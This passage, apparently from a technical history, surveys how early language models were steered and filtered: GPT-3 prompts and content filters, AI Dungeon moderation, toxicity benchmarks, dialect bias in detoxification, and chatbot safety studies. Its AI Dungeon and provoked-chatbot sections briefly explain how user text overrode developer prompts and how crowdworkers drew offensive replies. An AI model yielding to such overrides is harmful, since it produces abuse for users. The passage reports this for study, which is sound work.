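OpenAI advised developers to define the task in the prompt. In a version of its prompt-design guide that also covers Codex, its programming model of August 2021, OpenAI told them to be explicit about what they wanted and added, "Showing, not just telling, is often the secret to a good prompt." They could use instructions, examples or both. In a 2021 conference talk published by Girl Geek X (2021), OpenAI's Ashley Pilipiszyn taught prompt design as the way to build many applications on the same model.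 Developers could also use a prompt to describe an assistant's character, a method that Anthropic and DeepMind later tested at length.

The GPT-3 API was easy to start using, but learning to control it took longer. A developer writing for the software consultancy Scott Logic (2021) recalled that after experimenting with it for a while, he realised he "didn't really understand what was happening" or what the settings did. He went back to the documentation and wrote three articles, one on prompts, one on probabilities and randomness, and one on few-shot learning and fine-tuning.

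For safety, OpenAI relied on measures other than the prompt: it reviewed applications before they went live, provided filters to detect unsafe text, and monitored for misuse. It described these measures in the January 2022 post announcing InstructGPT as the default model. It said it would continue all three after the switch because InstructGPT still produced toxic and invented text.

### The content filter

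The filter was a separate classifier that developers could run on GPT-3's output before showing it to anyone. According to a reply in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, it labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe and was "built to err on the side of caution". In another thread, *Content-Filter JS code*, a developer's code describes the unsafe label as covering profanity, hateful or prejudiced language, sexual material and harmful portrayals of particular groups. The filter only supplied a label, so developers had to decide whether their program would block the text, replace it or generate another.

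A filter accepts or rejects text after the model has generated it, whereas GeDi acts during generation. Filtering is simpler and works with any model, but it leaves the user with nothing in place of rejected text.

One complaint on the forum shows a prompting failure and a filtering failure in the same output, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, a user had asked GPT-3 to continue a list of nouns related to animals. The output repeated several animals and then switched to a claim about Japanese words for "mouse" and "bird". A better prompt or a length limit might have prevented that. The filter then labelled this harmless text as unsafe, with a log-probability of −0.354 (about 70%), just above the user's cut-off of −0.355.

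### The rules on what developers could build

The third form of control was OpenAI's review of applications before they went live. *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers published by Packt, says in *Understanding use case guidelines* that every application needed OpenAI's approval and was judged individually. The book's sample project answered questions only from a file of answers that the developer supplied. Because the project was so limited, Packt expected it to fall into the category that OpenAI "almost always" approved.

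According to a reply in the forum thread *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI?*, open-ended chatbots were too risky because people might become attached to them, misuse them or lead them into medical or legal advice. According to another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, the rules reduced such risks by requiring chatbots to have a clear business purpose or user benefit. One participant objected that context matters, since a character in a game is unlikely to mislead anyone about the real world.

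These restrictions are good evidence that OpenAI did not trust a prompt to keep a general chatbot within safe limits. They are weaker evidence about prompts in particular, because attachment and misuse would also be problems with a perfectly obedient model, and the reasons given on the forum do not mention prompts failing.

The rules also seem to have been more than a patch for poor steering, because OpenAI kept them after InstructGPT became the default in January 2022. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that developers needed approval until October 2022 and had to register their applications until November. OpenAI also kept working on filters. It later offered developers a new moderation service, free for text from its API, and said in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that this reduced the chance of products "saying" the wrong thing.

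### AI Dungeon

The text adventure AI Dungeon was one of the first popular products to use GPT-3, and it was difficult to supervise. The Utah company Latitude launched it in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added a GPT-3 version in 2020. Players type what their character does, the game adds this to the story so far, and the model continues it. Players therefore write a large part of the prompt.

In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players were typing text that led the game to produce sexual content involving children, Wired reported the following month. OpenAI asked Latitude to act at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement that content moderation decisions are sometimes difficult, "but not this one". Latitude switched on a new filter at the end of April, and many players were furious. Some complained that it reacted to innocent phrases such as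 "8-year-old laptop". Others objected that Latitude's staff would read private stories the filter flagged, including legal ones about adults.

Latitude and OpenAI could see the original problem as a failure of prompting, but the players hardly could, since GPT-3 had continued the stories they were writing. A base model processes the developer's opening and the player's latest line as one text, and nothing in its training makes it obey the developer's part. The bias towards recent text that Zhao and colleagues found may make this worse, although they measured it only for short answers. A more careful opening from Latitude might have changed what an ordinary player saw, but a determined player could always override it with what they wrote next.

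The filter caused the false alarms, so no improvement to GPT-3 or its prompts would have removed them. The privacy dispute was over Latitude's policy for reviewing stories, and it would have remained even with an accurate filter, because someone would still have had to decide what to do with flagged stories.

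## Toxicity tests of the steering methods, 2020 and 2021

The developers of PPLM and GeDi had each tested their own method on toxic text. In 2020 and 2021, three research groups compared several methods under the same conditions, and two of them also measured the damage to harmless text. All three relied on automatic toxicity detectors, whose errors explain many of the results.

### The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark

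*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took sentences from a large collection of web pages and scored them from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a toxicity detector from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

The researchers chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and cut each one in half. The first halves became the benchmark's 100,000 prompts, which average about 12 tokens. About 22,000 of them score above 0.5 on their own and are classed as toxic.

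A model continues each prompt 25 times, adding up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation. The results go into two measures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they can be high even when toxic text is fairly rare. GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 48% on non-toxic prompts. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a 2.6% chance would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) drew one continuation per prompt from GPT-2 in a small replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, and found that 4.2% of those from non-toxic prompts scored above 0.5. The measures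 suit a company with so many users that it has to worry about rare failures, but they exaggerate how much toxicity a single user would see.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-3 and CTRL each had a toxicity probability of 50%, no better than GPT-2. CTRL's Wikipedia code made its text clearly less toxic when there was no prompt. With a prompt, the code lowered the toxicity probability only to 44%, so a dozen words of context largely cancelled its effect.

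### Word lists, labels, PPLM and further training

Gehman and colleagues then tried five ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. They trained one copy further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in their web collection. They trained another on a random sample of documents labeled toxic or non-toxic, as in CTRL, and used the non-toxic label to generate text. The other three methods did not change GPT-2's weights. A word filter gave zero probability to every word on a list of swear words and slurs. A "vocabulary shift" raised the scores of tokens associated with clean text. PPLM used the toxicity classifier that its developers had released.

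| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| Non-toxic label | 84% | 44% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Vocabulary shift | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on clean text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

PPLM ranked first, but the test doesn't show whether it was better than further training, because PPLM had fewer chances to fail. It took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, so the researchers generated 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25 and used only a tenth of the prompts. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, PPLM's 17% failure rate with 10 continuations would rise to 37% with 25. If a few prompts caused nearly all the failures, the rate would stay close to 17%. Further training's failure rate was 23%, which is between the two.

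The test of labels was also weak. Only about 2% of the documents in the web collection score as toxic, so if the researchers used their usual cut-off of 0.5, nearly every document in a random sample would have carried the same label. GPT-2 would then have had very few toxic examples to learn from. Schiller and colleagues had much better results with codes for arguments, after sorting a large training set by the attributes they wanted.

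The word filter failed because people can be insulting or threatening without swearing. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, steered or not, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while others ended with an opening quotation mark or broke off after a phrase such as "full of".

Gehman and colleagues, who did not test RLHF, concluded that no current method was "failsafe", but wrote that their results "highlight the promise of certain decoding methods, such as PPLM". They mainly recommended choosing training text more carefully. Perspective rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, and at least 40,000 of them had been shared on a Reddit forum that the site later quarantined.

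### DeepMind's comparison

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) repeated the benchmark with their own 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Sumanth Dathathri, the first author of the PPLM paper, was one of six researchers credited as equal contributors to the study, so inexperience with the method is unlikely to explain PPLM's results.

DeepMind tested three methods and several combinations of them. The first was a training filter: the researchers removed documents with high Perspective scores and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second was an output filter. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepted the first one it rated almost certainly non-toxic. If none passed, the program returned the least toxic of the four. The third method was PPLM.

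| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 8% | 1% |

Choosing among at most four finished texts worked much better than PPLM and took far less computation, since PPLM made 15 updates for every token. Adding PPLM to the two filters lowered the average maximum score slightly but left the toxicity probability unchanged. PPLM also needed new settings, with a step size of 15 for the standard model and 25 for the model trained on filtered text, whereas Gehman and colleagues had used 0.02 for GPT-2.

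These figures are a strong practical argument against using PPLM to reduce toxicity, but Welbl and colleagues did not make that argument. They described both PPLM and the output filter as highly effective on the automatic measures. They did not test GeDi or DExperts.

At least three annotators from a pool of 49 rated each of 300 continuations per version. Their average toxicity rating fell broadly in line with the automatic score, confirming that the methods reduced toxicity. They saw little change in quality, with the shares of text they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt differing from the standard model's by at most 4 percentage points.

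### High scores that people rejected

After strong detoxification, the annotators judged most continuations with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.75 not to be toxic.

This can happen even if the detector itself stays the same. Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, and a detector flags 90 of the toxic texts and 20 harmless ones. About 18% of its alarms are false. A developer then removes nine tenths of the toxic texts. The detector now flags 9 toxic texts and the same 20 harmless ones, so 69% of its alarms are false. (These numbers are invented.)

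Many of the false alarms at DeepMind involved words for minorities. Among continuations with a toxicity score above 0.5, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the standard model and 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers checked 50 such texts and considered about a third harmless, a third toxic and the rest unclear. Further tuning to lower the model's score would therefore have removed a good deal of harmless text about gay people. Welbl and colleagues said it was unclear whether lowering scores further would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

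The benchmark's short continuations added to the errors. Twenty tokens often give too little context to judge a text, and cutting a text at a fixed length can leave only the first few letters of an innocent word, which may spell a rude one. Perspective and the annotators tended to agree more on longer texts.

### Harm to dialects and to text about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, asked what detoxification did to harmless text. They applied PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and an output filter that chose the least toxic of ten texts to a medium-sized GPT-2. Then they measured its perplexity on real, non-toxic tweets:

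perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_<t))

Here n is the number of tokens. If perplexity doubles, the model gives each token, on average, half the probability it did before. If a model's perplexity on a kind of text rises sharply, the model is also less likely to write such text.

The researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American English, a group of dialects with their own grammar and pronunciation, and the other in what they called White-Aligned English. Differences within a pair should therefore mostly reflect dialect. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

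| Method | Perplexity on harmless tweets | Crowdworkers' comparison with unsteered GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 2.1 times as high for White-Aligned English, 4.3 times for tweets naming minorities | Less fluent |
| GeDi | Ratio of African-American to White-Aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400 as steering grew stronger | Less fluent; more than 80% found it less relevant to the prompt |
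| Further training | Rose most for African-American English and tweets naming minorities | Not rated less fluent |
| Output filter | Unchanged, because it acts only on finished text | Less fluent |

The figure of almost 400 needs some care, because a few very improbable tokens can raise perplexity sharply. In a 20-token tweet, cutting a single token's probability to a millionth of its former value doubles the perplexity. GeDi sharply reduces the probability of many tokens. At its developers' usual strength of 30, Xu and colleagues got nearly infinite perplexities, so they used 0.3 in their main comparison of methods. Perplexity on other people's tweets measures how poorly a steered model predicts their language, not how well its own sentences read. Salesforce's raters had found GeDi's own text almost as fluent as ordinary GPT-2 text.

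The crowdworkers' judgements are more direct evidence of harm. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models add 30 tokens. Workers compared each steered continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English, with the largest drop in relevance. Workers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often with these prompts as with White-Aligned ones. One of GeDi's continuations was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". The test used only 100 prompts, but the result agrees with the perplexities.

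At DeepMind, Welbl and colleagues found similar harm from the training filter, which does not use guided decoding. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose more for tweets in African-American English than for White-Aligned tweets. It also rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about male actors, creating a gap where the standard model had predicted both almost equally well. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the largest increase, although the standard model had predicted them best.

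A small change in loss does not show that a method is harmless, and Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts a text x with probability c(x), which is never below ε, and the program keeps trying until it accepts one. The probability of producing x becomes

p′(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all texts that the filter accepts. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, p′(x) is at least ε · p(x). The loss per token can therefore rise by no more than −(ln ε)/n. Take a filter that rejects 99% of all 100-token texts about actresses. The loss on those texts would rise by at most 0.046 per token, which is hard to notice beside the standard model's loss of about 3.4. The perplexity test in Xu and colleagues' study could not detect any harm from their output filter for a related reason, but the crowdworkers did.

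### How a detector's errors spread

Xu and colleagues traced the harm to two problems with the labelled comments used to train detectors. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misread it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so classifiers come to treat the words for these groups as signs of toxicity. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English as offensive. Welbl and colleagues found the same tendency in Perspective, which gave a score above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English and 15.4% of White-Aligned ones.

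In guided decoding, the classifier's mistakes enter the calculation for every token. If a classifier gives a harmless phrase in African-American English a 0.4 chance of being clean and the equivalent phrase in White-Aligned English a 0.8 chance, a strength of 1 halves the first phrase's probability relative to the second. A strength of 5 cuts that relative probability to 1/32 of its value in the base model, and a strength of 10 cuts it to about 1/1,000. The strength is an exponent that also increases the penalty on real insults, so a developer can't raise that penalty without amplifying the classifier's errors. PPLM has no such exponent, but a larger step size pushes the activations further in the same mistaken direction.

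Other methods also pass on the detector's errors. A training filter deletes the text that the detector misjudges, so the model has less chance to learn the dialect. Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering with Perspective could remove writing by African-American authors. Further training on "clean" text makes a model forget the dialect, and the effect grows with longer training. Xu and colleagues attributed the problem to detoxification with biased data, whatever the technique. They expected prompts and control codes to show similar biases but tested neither.

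Some findings, such as PPLM's slowness and the almost 400-fold gap between dialects under GeDi, apply only to guided decoding. Guided decoding also has an advantage that the studies did not measure. A developer who discovers that a guide is biased can replace it and keep the base model, whereas a model trained on badly filtered text must be retrained.

RLHF can have the same problem, because its reward model is also trained on people's judgements. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after a program translated the prompts and answers into African-American English. All 17 chose the better answer less often after translation, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

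The translated text may explain part of this, since speakers of the dialect had rated such translations as only moderately natural. All 17 models also gave lower scores to translated answers, but when people had written both versions of a text, only 6 models clearly favoured the mainstream version and 9 favoured the African-American one. The evidence shows that human feedback does not automatically remove bias against a dialect, but it doesn't show whether RLHF is better or worse than guided decoding in this respect.

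### A detector that kept changing

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, sent the benchmark's 100,000 prompts to Perspective again in February 2023. The number that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676 because Jigsaw had retrained the detector. Scores from different years were therefore not comparable, even for identical text.

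Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored saved outputs from PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and further training on clean text. Toxicity scores fell overall, and most of the older methods kept their relative ranking. Further training was the exception and looked better than it had at publication, which slightly weakens the case for choosing guided decoding over it.

The original comparison also had a bias in the opposite direction, in favour of further training. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective both to choose the clean documents for further training and to grade the result, whereas PPLM's classifier had been trained separately. The further-trained model could therefore learn what Perspective scored as toxic, including its mistakes. DeepMind's training filter had the same advantage, although the researchers deliberately used a different classifier for the output filter. *Datasets for Fairness in Language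 Models* (2025), a survey, criticises RealToxicityPrompts for relying on Perspective as both labeller and judge.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this criticism in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, after reviewing 241 papers that used or studied the detector. They argue that when the same tool filters the training data and grades the model, a model that has absorbed the tool's errors will score well because of them. They also dispute treating a score as the probability that a text is toxic, as Gehman's and Welbl's teams both did. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a test set in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic text is much rarer on the web, so a web text that scores 0.5 should have a much lower than 50% chance of being toxic.

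The replication by Surana and colleagues shows that a very good score can be hard to interpret. In their main test, no continuation from GPT-2 steered with DExperts scored 0.5 or more. On prompts designed to bring out prejudice without slurs or swearing, 98.5% of continuations passed. But these were also scored with Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically misses this kind of hate speech, so the true pass rate may be lower.

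Perspective, the original detector in these tests, will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million existing texts, but after it closes, researchers won't be able to use it to repeat any of these tests or to score a new model's output.

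## Chatbot builders compare the methods in conversation

The toxicity tests scored short continuations of web text, but a chatbot has to answer what the user has just written, within a few seconds, and keep making sense over many turns. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups building chatbots compared ways of controlling them, chose one, and often explained why in their papers.

### Conversations with 28 chatbots

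In their early comparison of trained labels with weighted decoding, See and colleagues also asked people to talk to 28 versions of their chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers tested each version. They chatted with it for six turns, then rated how fluent it was, how well it seemed to listen and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

The labels set a level for the whole conversation. In training examples with a question label of 7, for instance, 70% of the replies contained a question mark, but the label did not specify which replies should be questions. Raising the label from 0 to 10 increased the share of replies with a question from 1.4% to 97.7%.

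When the researchers added weighted decoding to prevent repetition, that maximum fell to 79.7%. The rule penalised word pairs that the chatbot had already used, such as "do you" or "what is", which appear in many questions. When the researchers instead applied the penalty only after the search, to rank the finished candidates, the share rose to 99.5%. This was a small, early case of applying a control to the whole reply rather than to each word.

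The version people enjoyed most used both methods, with a label to control question-asking and weighted decoding to reduce repetition. It asked a question in about two thirds of its replies and scored 3.1 out of 4. That score matched the winner's in a recent chatbot competition, though the winner's developers had used about 12 times as much training data.

Weighted decoding also had a stronger effect than labels when the aim was to use rarer words. People compared the chatbot directly with a version that controlled only repetition. They found it more interesting 75.5% of the time when it used weighted decoding with a moderate weight, and 56.2% of the time when it used a label that made its words about as rare. The moderate weight made its replies somewhat less fluent and sensible.

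Choosing a weight was still difficult. After reading 100 examples, the researchers picked a setting that seemed to make the chatbot more responsive to its partner, but crowdworkers rated this version a slightly worse listener than the one without the control. See and colleagues concluded that "it is safer to learn" a control in training, because changing the scores during generation can make a reply less appropriate. They also noted that labels require retraining and examples of the wanted property. Weighted decoding needs neither, but it slows generation.

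### PPLM against trained labels

In 2020, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, repeated the comparison at Facebook with a much larger chatbot of 2.7 billion parameters. They wanted it to reply in any of 217 styles, such as "Scholarly" or "Cowardly", and tried three methods:

- The chatbot takes an existing reply from the training data as a first draft and writes a new one in the requested style.
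- PPLM uses a small classifier to push the chatbot's activations towards the style while it writes.
- The developers fine-tune the chatbot on conversations with a style label at the end of the input, much as in CTRL.

The only conversations with style labels were about pictures, and a chatbot trained on them kept referring to pictures that were not there. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on these conversations and used it to label ordinary ones, which became the training data for the third method. The classifier matched the original label only 13.0% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for random guessing.

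Starting from an existing reply weakened the style control, so the researchers dropped that method. They then compared training with labels to PPLM, using classifiers to evaluate the results.

| Measure | Trained labels | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Right sentiment, positive or negative | 82.2% | 76.7% |
| Time per text | 3.0 seconds | 69.4 seconds |
| Right style out of 217 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Time per text | 1.7 seconds | 45.6 seconds |

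PPLM came fairly close on sentiment, one of the tasks its developers designed it for, but took 23 times as long. On the 217 styles it did little better than chance. Both style scores are hard to interpret because the classifier that scored the replies was so often wrong about human-written text. The same classifier also seems to have labelled the training data, which would favour the trained labels.

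For sentiment, PPLM needed 0.4 hours of training on eight graphics processors, compared with 10.5 hours for the labels. For the 217 styles, it needed 13.5 hours, compared with 9.6 for the labels, but used much less memory.

Smith and colleagues said they dropped PPLM because it did not work well with so many styles and because "inference is a lot slower". They acknowledged that PPLM can adjust a style gradually and steer away from one, which is harder with labels. They dropped it before the human evaluation, so no person compared its replies with the other method's.

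The human evaluation covered only chatbots trained with labels. After a conversation, people chose the chatbot's style from five options. When the chatbot was given a label at generation, they chose correctly 35% of the time if three quarters of its training examples had labels, and 41% if all of them did. Without a label at generation, they were right between 14% and 18% of the time. Using the label lowered the human-likeness score of the chatbot trained on three-quarters labeled examples from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5, but had little effect on how relevant or engaging people found it.

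### Training an adapter to imitate PPLM

Andrea Madotto and Sumanth Dathathri had both helped develop PPLM, so they had good reason to make it work in a chatbot. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied it to DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit conversations. PPLM could control the replies, but the researchers wrote that its computing cost made the chatbot "unsuitable for interactive usage". They kept PPLM as a way to produce training data instead:

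1. They trained one-layer classifiers to recognise positive text, negative text, questions and three news topics. The training examples did not have to be conversations.
2. They took 1,100 short openings from 100 conversations and set aside a fifth of them for testing.
3. For each attribute, PPLM steered DialoGPT's replies to the remaining openings. This was slow, but it happened before any user was waiting.
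4. The researchers inserted an adapter, a small set of new weights, after every layer of DialoGPT. They trained the adapters to predict the PPLM replies token by token and left DialoGPT's own weights alone.
5. In conversation, DialoGPT ran with the adapter for the wanted attribute and without PPLM.

If h is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a token, the adapter changes it to

h + ReLU(LN(h) · W_E) · W_D

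LN puts the numbers on a common scale, W_E compresses them into a shorter list, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_D expands the list back to its original length. Because the adapter adds its result to h, it only has to learn the difference between an ordinary reply and a steered one. The adapter for each attribute added less than 1.5% to the number of weights.

The adapters controlled the replies better than PPLM, the method they had learned from. When the target was positive text, a separate classifier judged 93% of the adapters' replies positive, compared with 75% of PPLM's. For negative text the figures were 73% and 52%, and for sport 83% and 59%. People who compared pairs of replies ranked the adapters first for matching the target attribute, followed by PPLM, weighted decoding and ordinary DialoGPT, although the gap between the last two was not statistically significant.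 Their ratings of how human the replies seemed did not differ significantly between methods.

Selection may explain part of the adapters' lead. Every method generated ten replies and kept the one that its classifier scored best, so the adapters probably learned from PPLM's better replies and then had their own replies selected in the same way. The adapters also relied on a narrow range of obvious words. For example, one positive reply about Christmas decorations ended with "So creative and creative!!"

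Madotto and colleagues reported 148.5 seconds per token for PPLM and 0.123 for the adapters. The PPLM figure looks too high, since Salesforce had measured about 3 seconds per token with GPT2-XL. It may be the time for a whole reply or batch. PPLM was too slow for conversation by any of these measurements.

PPLM also had trouble controlling replies. DialoGPT tended to reply positively, so negative steering needed larger or more numerous updates, and only a narrow range of settings gave replies that were both negative and fluent. A conversation also leaves less room for steering than an opening such as "The issue focused on". If the user asks a specific question, a reply steered towards sport or business may seem unrelated.

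The researchers mentioned GeDi, which also appeared in 2020, but did not test it. They showed that developers could avoid PPLM's delay by training, but did not establish whether other forms of guided decoding were also too slow.

In his doctoral thesis, *Taming the Beast*, Madotto (2021) called the "lack of explicit control over the generated responses" one of the main obstacles to the wide commercial use of chatbots built on a single neural network. Older assistants used hand-written rules, which a developer could change directly.

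### A safety filter or safety in the weights

Facebook's next comparison was about offensive replies. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, started with BlenderBot, Facebook's own 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot. (The first author, Jing Xu, did not lead the study of detoxification and dialects described earlier.)

The simplest method used a separate classifier to check both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either one, the program changed the subject with a stock sentence such as "How about we talk about X?", choosing X from 1,087 safe topics.

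The other main method, which the researchers called "baked-in" safety, trained the same behaviour into the chatbot. Wherever the classifier flagged the last message or the reply in a training conversation, a program replaced the reply with a change of subject. The chatbot then trained on the altered conversations in the usual way and needed no classifier afterwards. When a user wrote that women belong in the home, ordinary BlenderBot agreed, while the retrained version suggested talking about Piccadilly Circus.

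Xu and colleagues did not simply delete the offensive examples, because a chatbot trained without examples of abuse does not learn how to answer it. BlenderBot often copied words from the user's message, so it might repeat an insult.

To make the test difficult, the researchers asked crowdworkers to provoke several chatbots into saying something offensive. They collected 5,784 such conversations and kept 180 for testing. Three people judged each version's reply to the same conversations. Other people read pairs of ordinary chats and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

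| Version | Replies judged safe | Preferred to ordinary BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Safety trained in from the start | 68.3% | 45% |
| Safety added by fine-tuning | 75.6% | 46% |
| Separate classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier also trained on provoked conversations | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, with a second classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% | 51% |

None of the preferences differs significantly from 50%, so these safeguards did not clearly make the chatbot less enjoyable. The chatbot was safer with a separate classifier than after fine-tuning on replies altered with the classifier's help. The fine-tuned chatbot had to use the same weights to detect unsafe content and write replies, and it had apparently only partly learned to match the classifier's judgements.

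The 94.4% figure may overstate how well the improved classifier works. The test conversations came from crowdworkers' attempts to provoke six other versions, including the fine-tuned version and the one with the ordinary classifier. The crowdworkers therefore had a chance to find weaknesses in those two, but not in the improved classifier. This does not affect the comparison between 87.2% and 75.6%.

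A filter can also spoil harmless conversations. The classifier for sensitive topics, when used alone, changed the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and only 37% of people preferred that chatbot to the original. The improved safety classifier changed the subject in 0.3% of ordinary replies. People also liked a chatbot with trained-in safety less when it gave a vague apology than when it changed the subject.

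The researchers recommended the improved classifier, but in the long term they wanted to build safety into the model itself. A separate filter makes a published model harder to share and takes extra computing power, and users can remove it.

Methods that acted on each word played little part in the final comparison. On Reddit conversations, banning a list of offensive words reduced the share of BlenderBot's replies that a classifier flagged from 10.0% to only 9.1%, or to 7.9% with a different list. The researchers gave up on the lists because the chatbot could still form an offensive reply from harmless words. They did not try PPLM, which they called "slow at inference time" and not necessarily better than trained labels, citing Smith and colleagues. They noted that GeDi needed much less computation than PPLM, but did not test it either.

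Trained labels had mixed results here. A "Safe" label lowered the share of flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1% in a smaller chatbot, but only from 10.0% to 8.0% when the researchers added it to the large one by fine-tuning. In the provoked conversations, people judged 60.0% of replies from a smaller chatbot with a "Calm" label to be safe, compared with 62.2% for a similar chatbot without the label.

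Even the best filter missed offensive replies that depended on context. For example, the chatbot with the improved classifier replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there when asked whether it had a least favourite country. Xu and colleagues asked whether a 3.4% failure rate under attack was acceptable for a product, but did not claim to know the answer.

### LaMDA filters and ranks finished replies

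*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) describes a family of Google dialogue models, with up to 137 billion parameters, that combined training with a filter. Google first trained the models to predict the next token in 1.56 trillion words of web text and public conversations, then fine-tuned them to judge replies as well as write them. The finished system writes several candidate replies, removes those it scores as unsafe, checks factual claims against outside sources, and ranks the replies to find the best.

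The scores came from human judgements. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, and others marked each reply as sensible or not, specific to the conversation or not, and interesting or not. Separate labels covered safety. Sensibleness alone would have been a poor basis for ranking, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it.

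Like guided decoding, reranking combines a language model's probabilities with a classifier's scores, but the classifier scores complete replies, and only a few of them. The drawback is that the model must generate several replies for each one used. Before fine-tuning, LaMDA generated 16 candidates and selected one based on its probability and length.

Whether this works depends on how often the model writes an acceptable reply. If each candidate is acceptable with probability s, independently of the others, then all n candidates fail with probability

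(1 − s)^n

The chance that all 16 candidates fail is about 1 in 65,000 when s = 0.5 and 44% when s = 0.05. Candidates for the same message tend to resemble each other, so the real failure rate would be higher. Filtering therefore works well for avoiding a fault that the model shows only some of the time, but not for getting something it rarely does. The same was true of topics in the PPLM experiments, where choosing among ordinary GPT-2 texts hardly helped. Fine-tuning makes good replies more common, so the filter has more of them to choose from.

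Thoppilan and colleagues called filtering with a fine-tuned classifier a "promising approach" to safety. They found that making LaMDA larger improved conversation quality but did much less for safety and factual support. Fine-tuning improved all three, though the model remained below human level on safety and factual support.

Between See and colleagues' work and LaMDA, chatbot builders moved from steering each word to training control into the model and filtering whole replies. They still had control at inference, because a filter acts while the chatbot is running and developers can replace it without retraining the chatbot. OpenAI's content filter for GPT-3 only labelled finished text, whereas LaMDA could choose another reply.

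The evidence for this shift is fairly narrow. Three of the five studies came from Facebook and had overlapping authors, and the later two started from closely related chatbots. The builders also used PPLM to represent the newer forms of guided decoding, so their objection that guided decoding is slow applies to PPLM and not to GeDi. A reasonable explanation for the filters' success is that whole replies are easier to judge than unfinished ones, but the builders did not test this by comparing filters with a fast guided method.

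LaMDA's developers also used prompts. To give the model a role, such as teaching or recommending content, they began the conversation with a few turns written for that role. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model took on their roles fairly well, but people found the fine-tuned model's replies significantly more helpful.

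## Assistants made by a long prompt: Anthropic's HHH prompt and DeepMind's Gopher

In December 2021, Anthropic and DeepMind each tested whether a longer prompt than LaMDA's could turn a base model into a general assistant without fine-tuning. Anthropic's prompt contained fourteen sample conversations, and DeepMind's contained one.

### Anthropic's fourteen conversations

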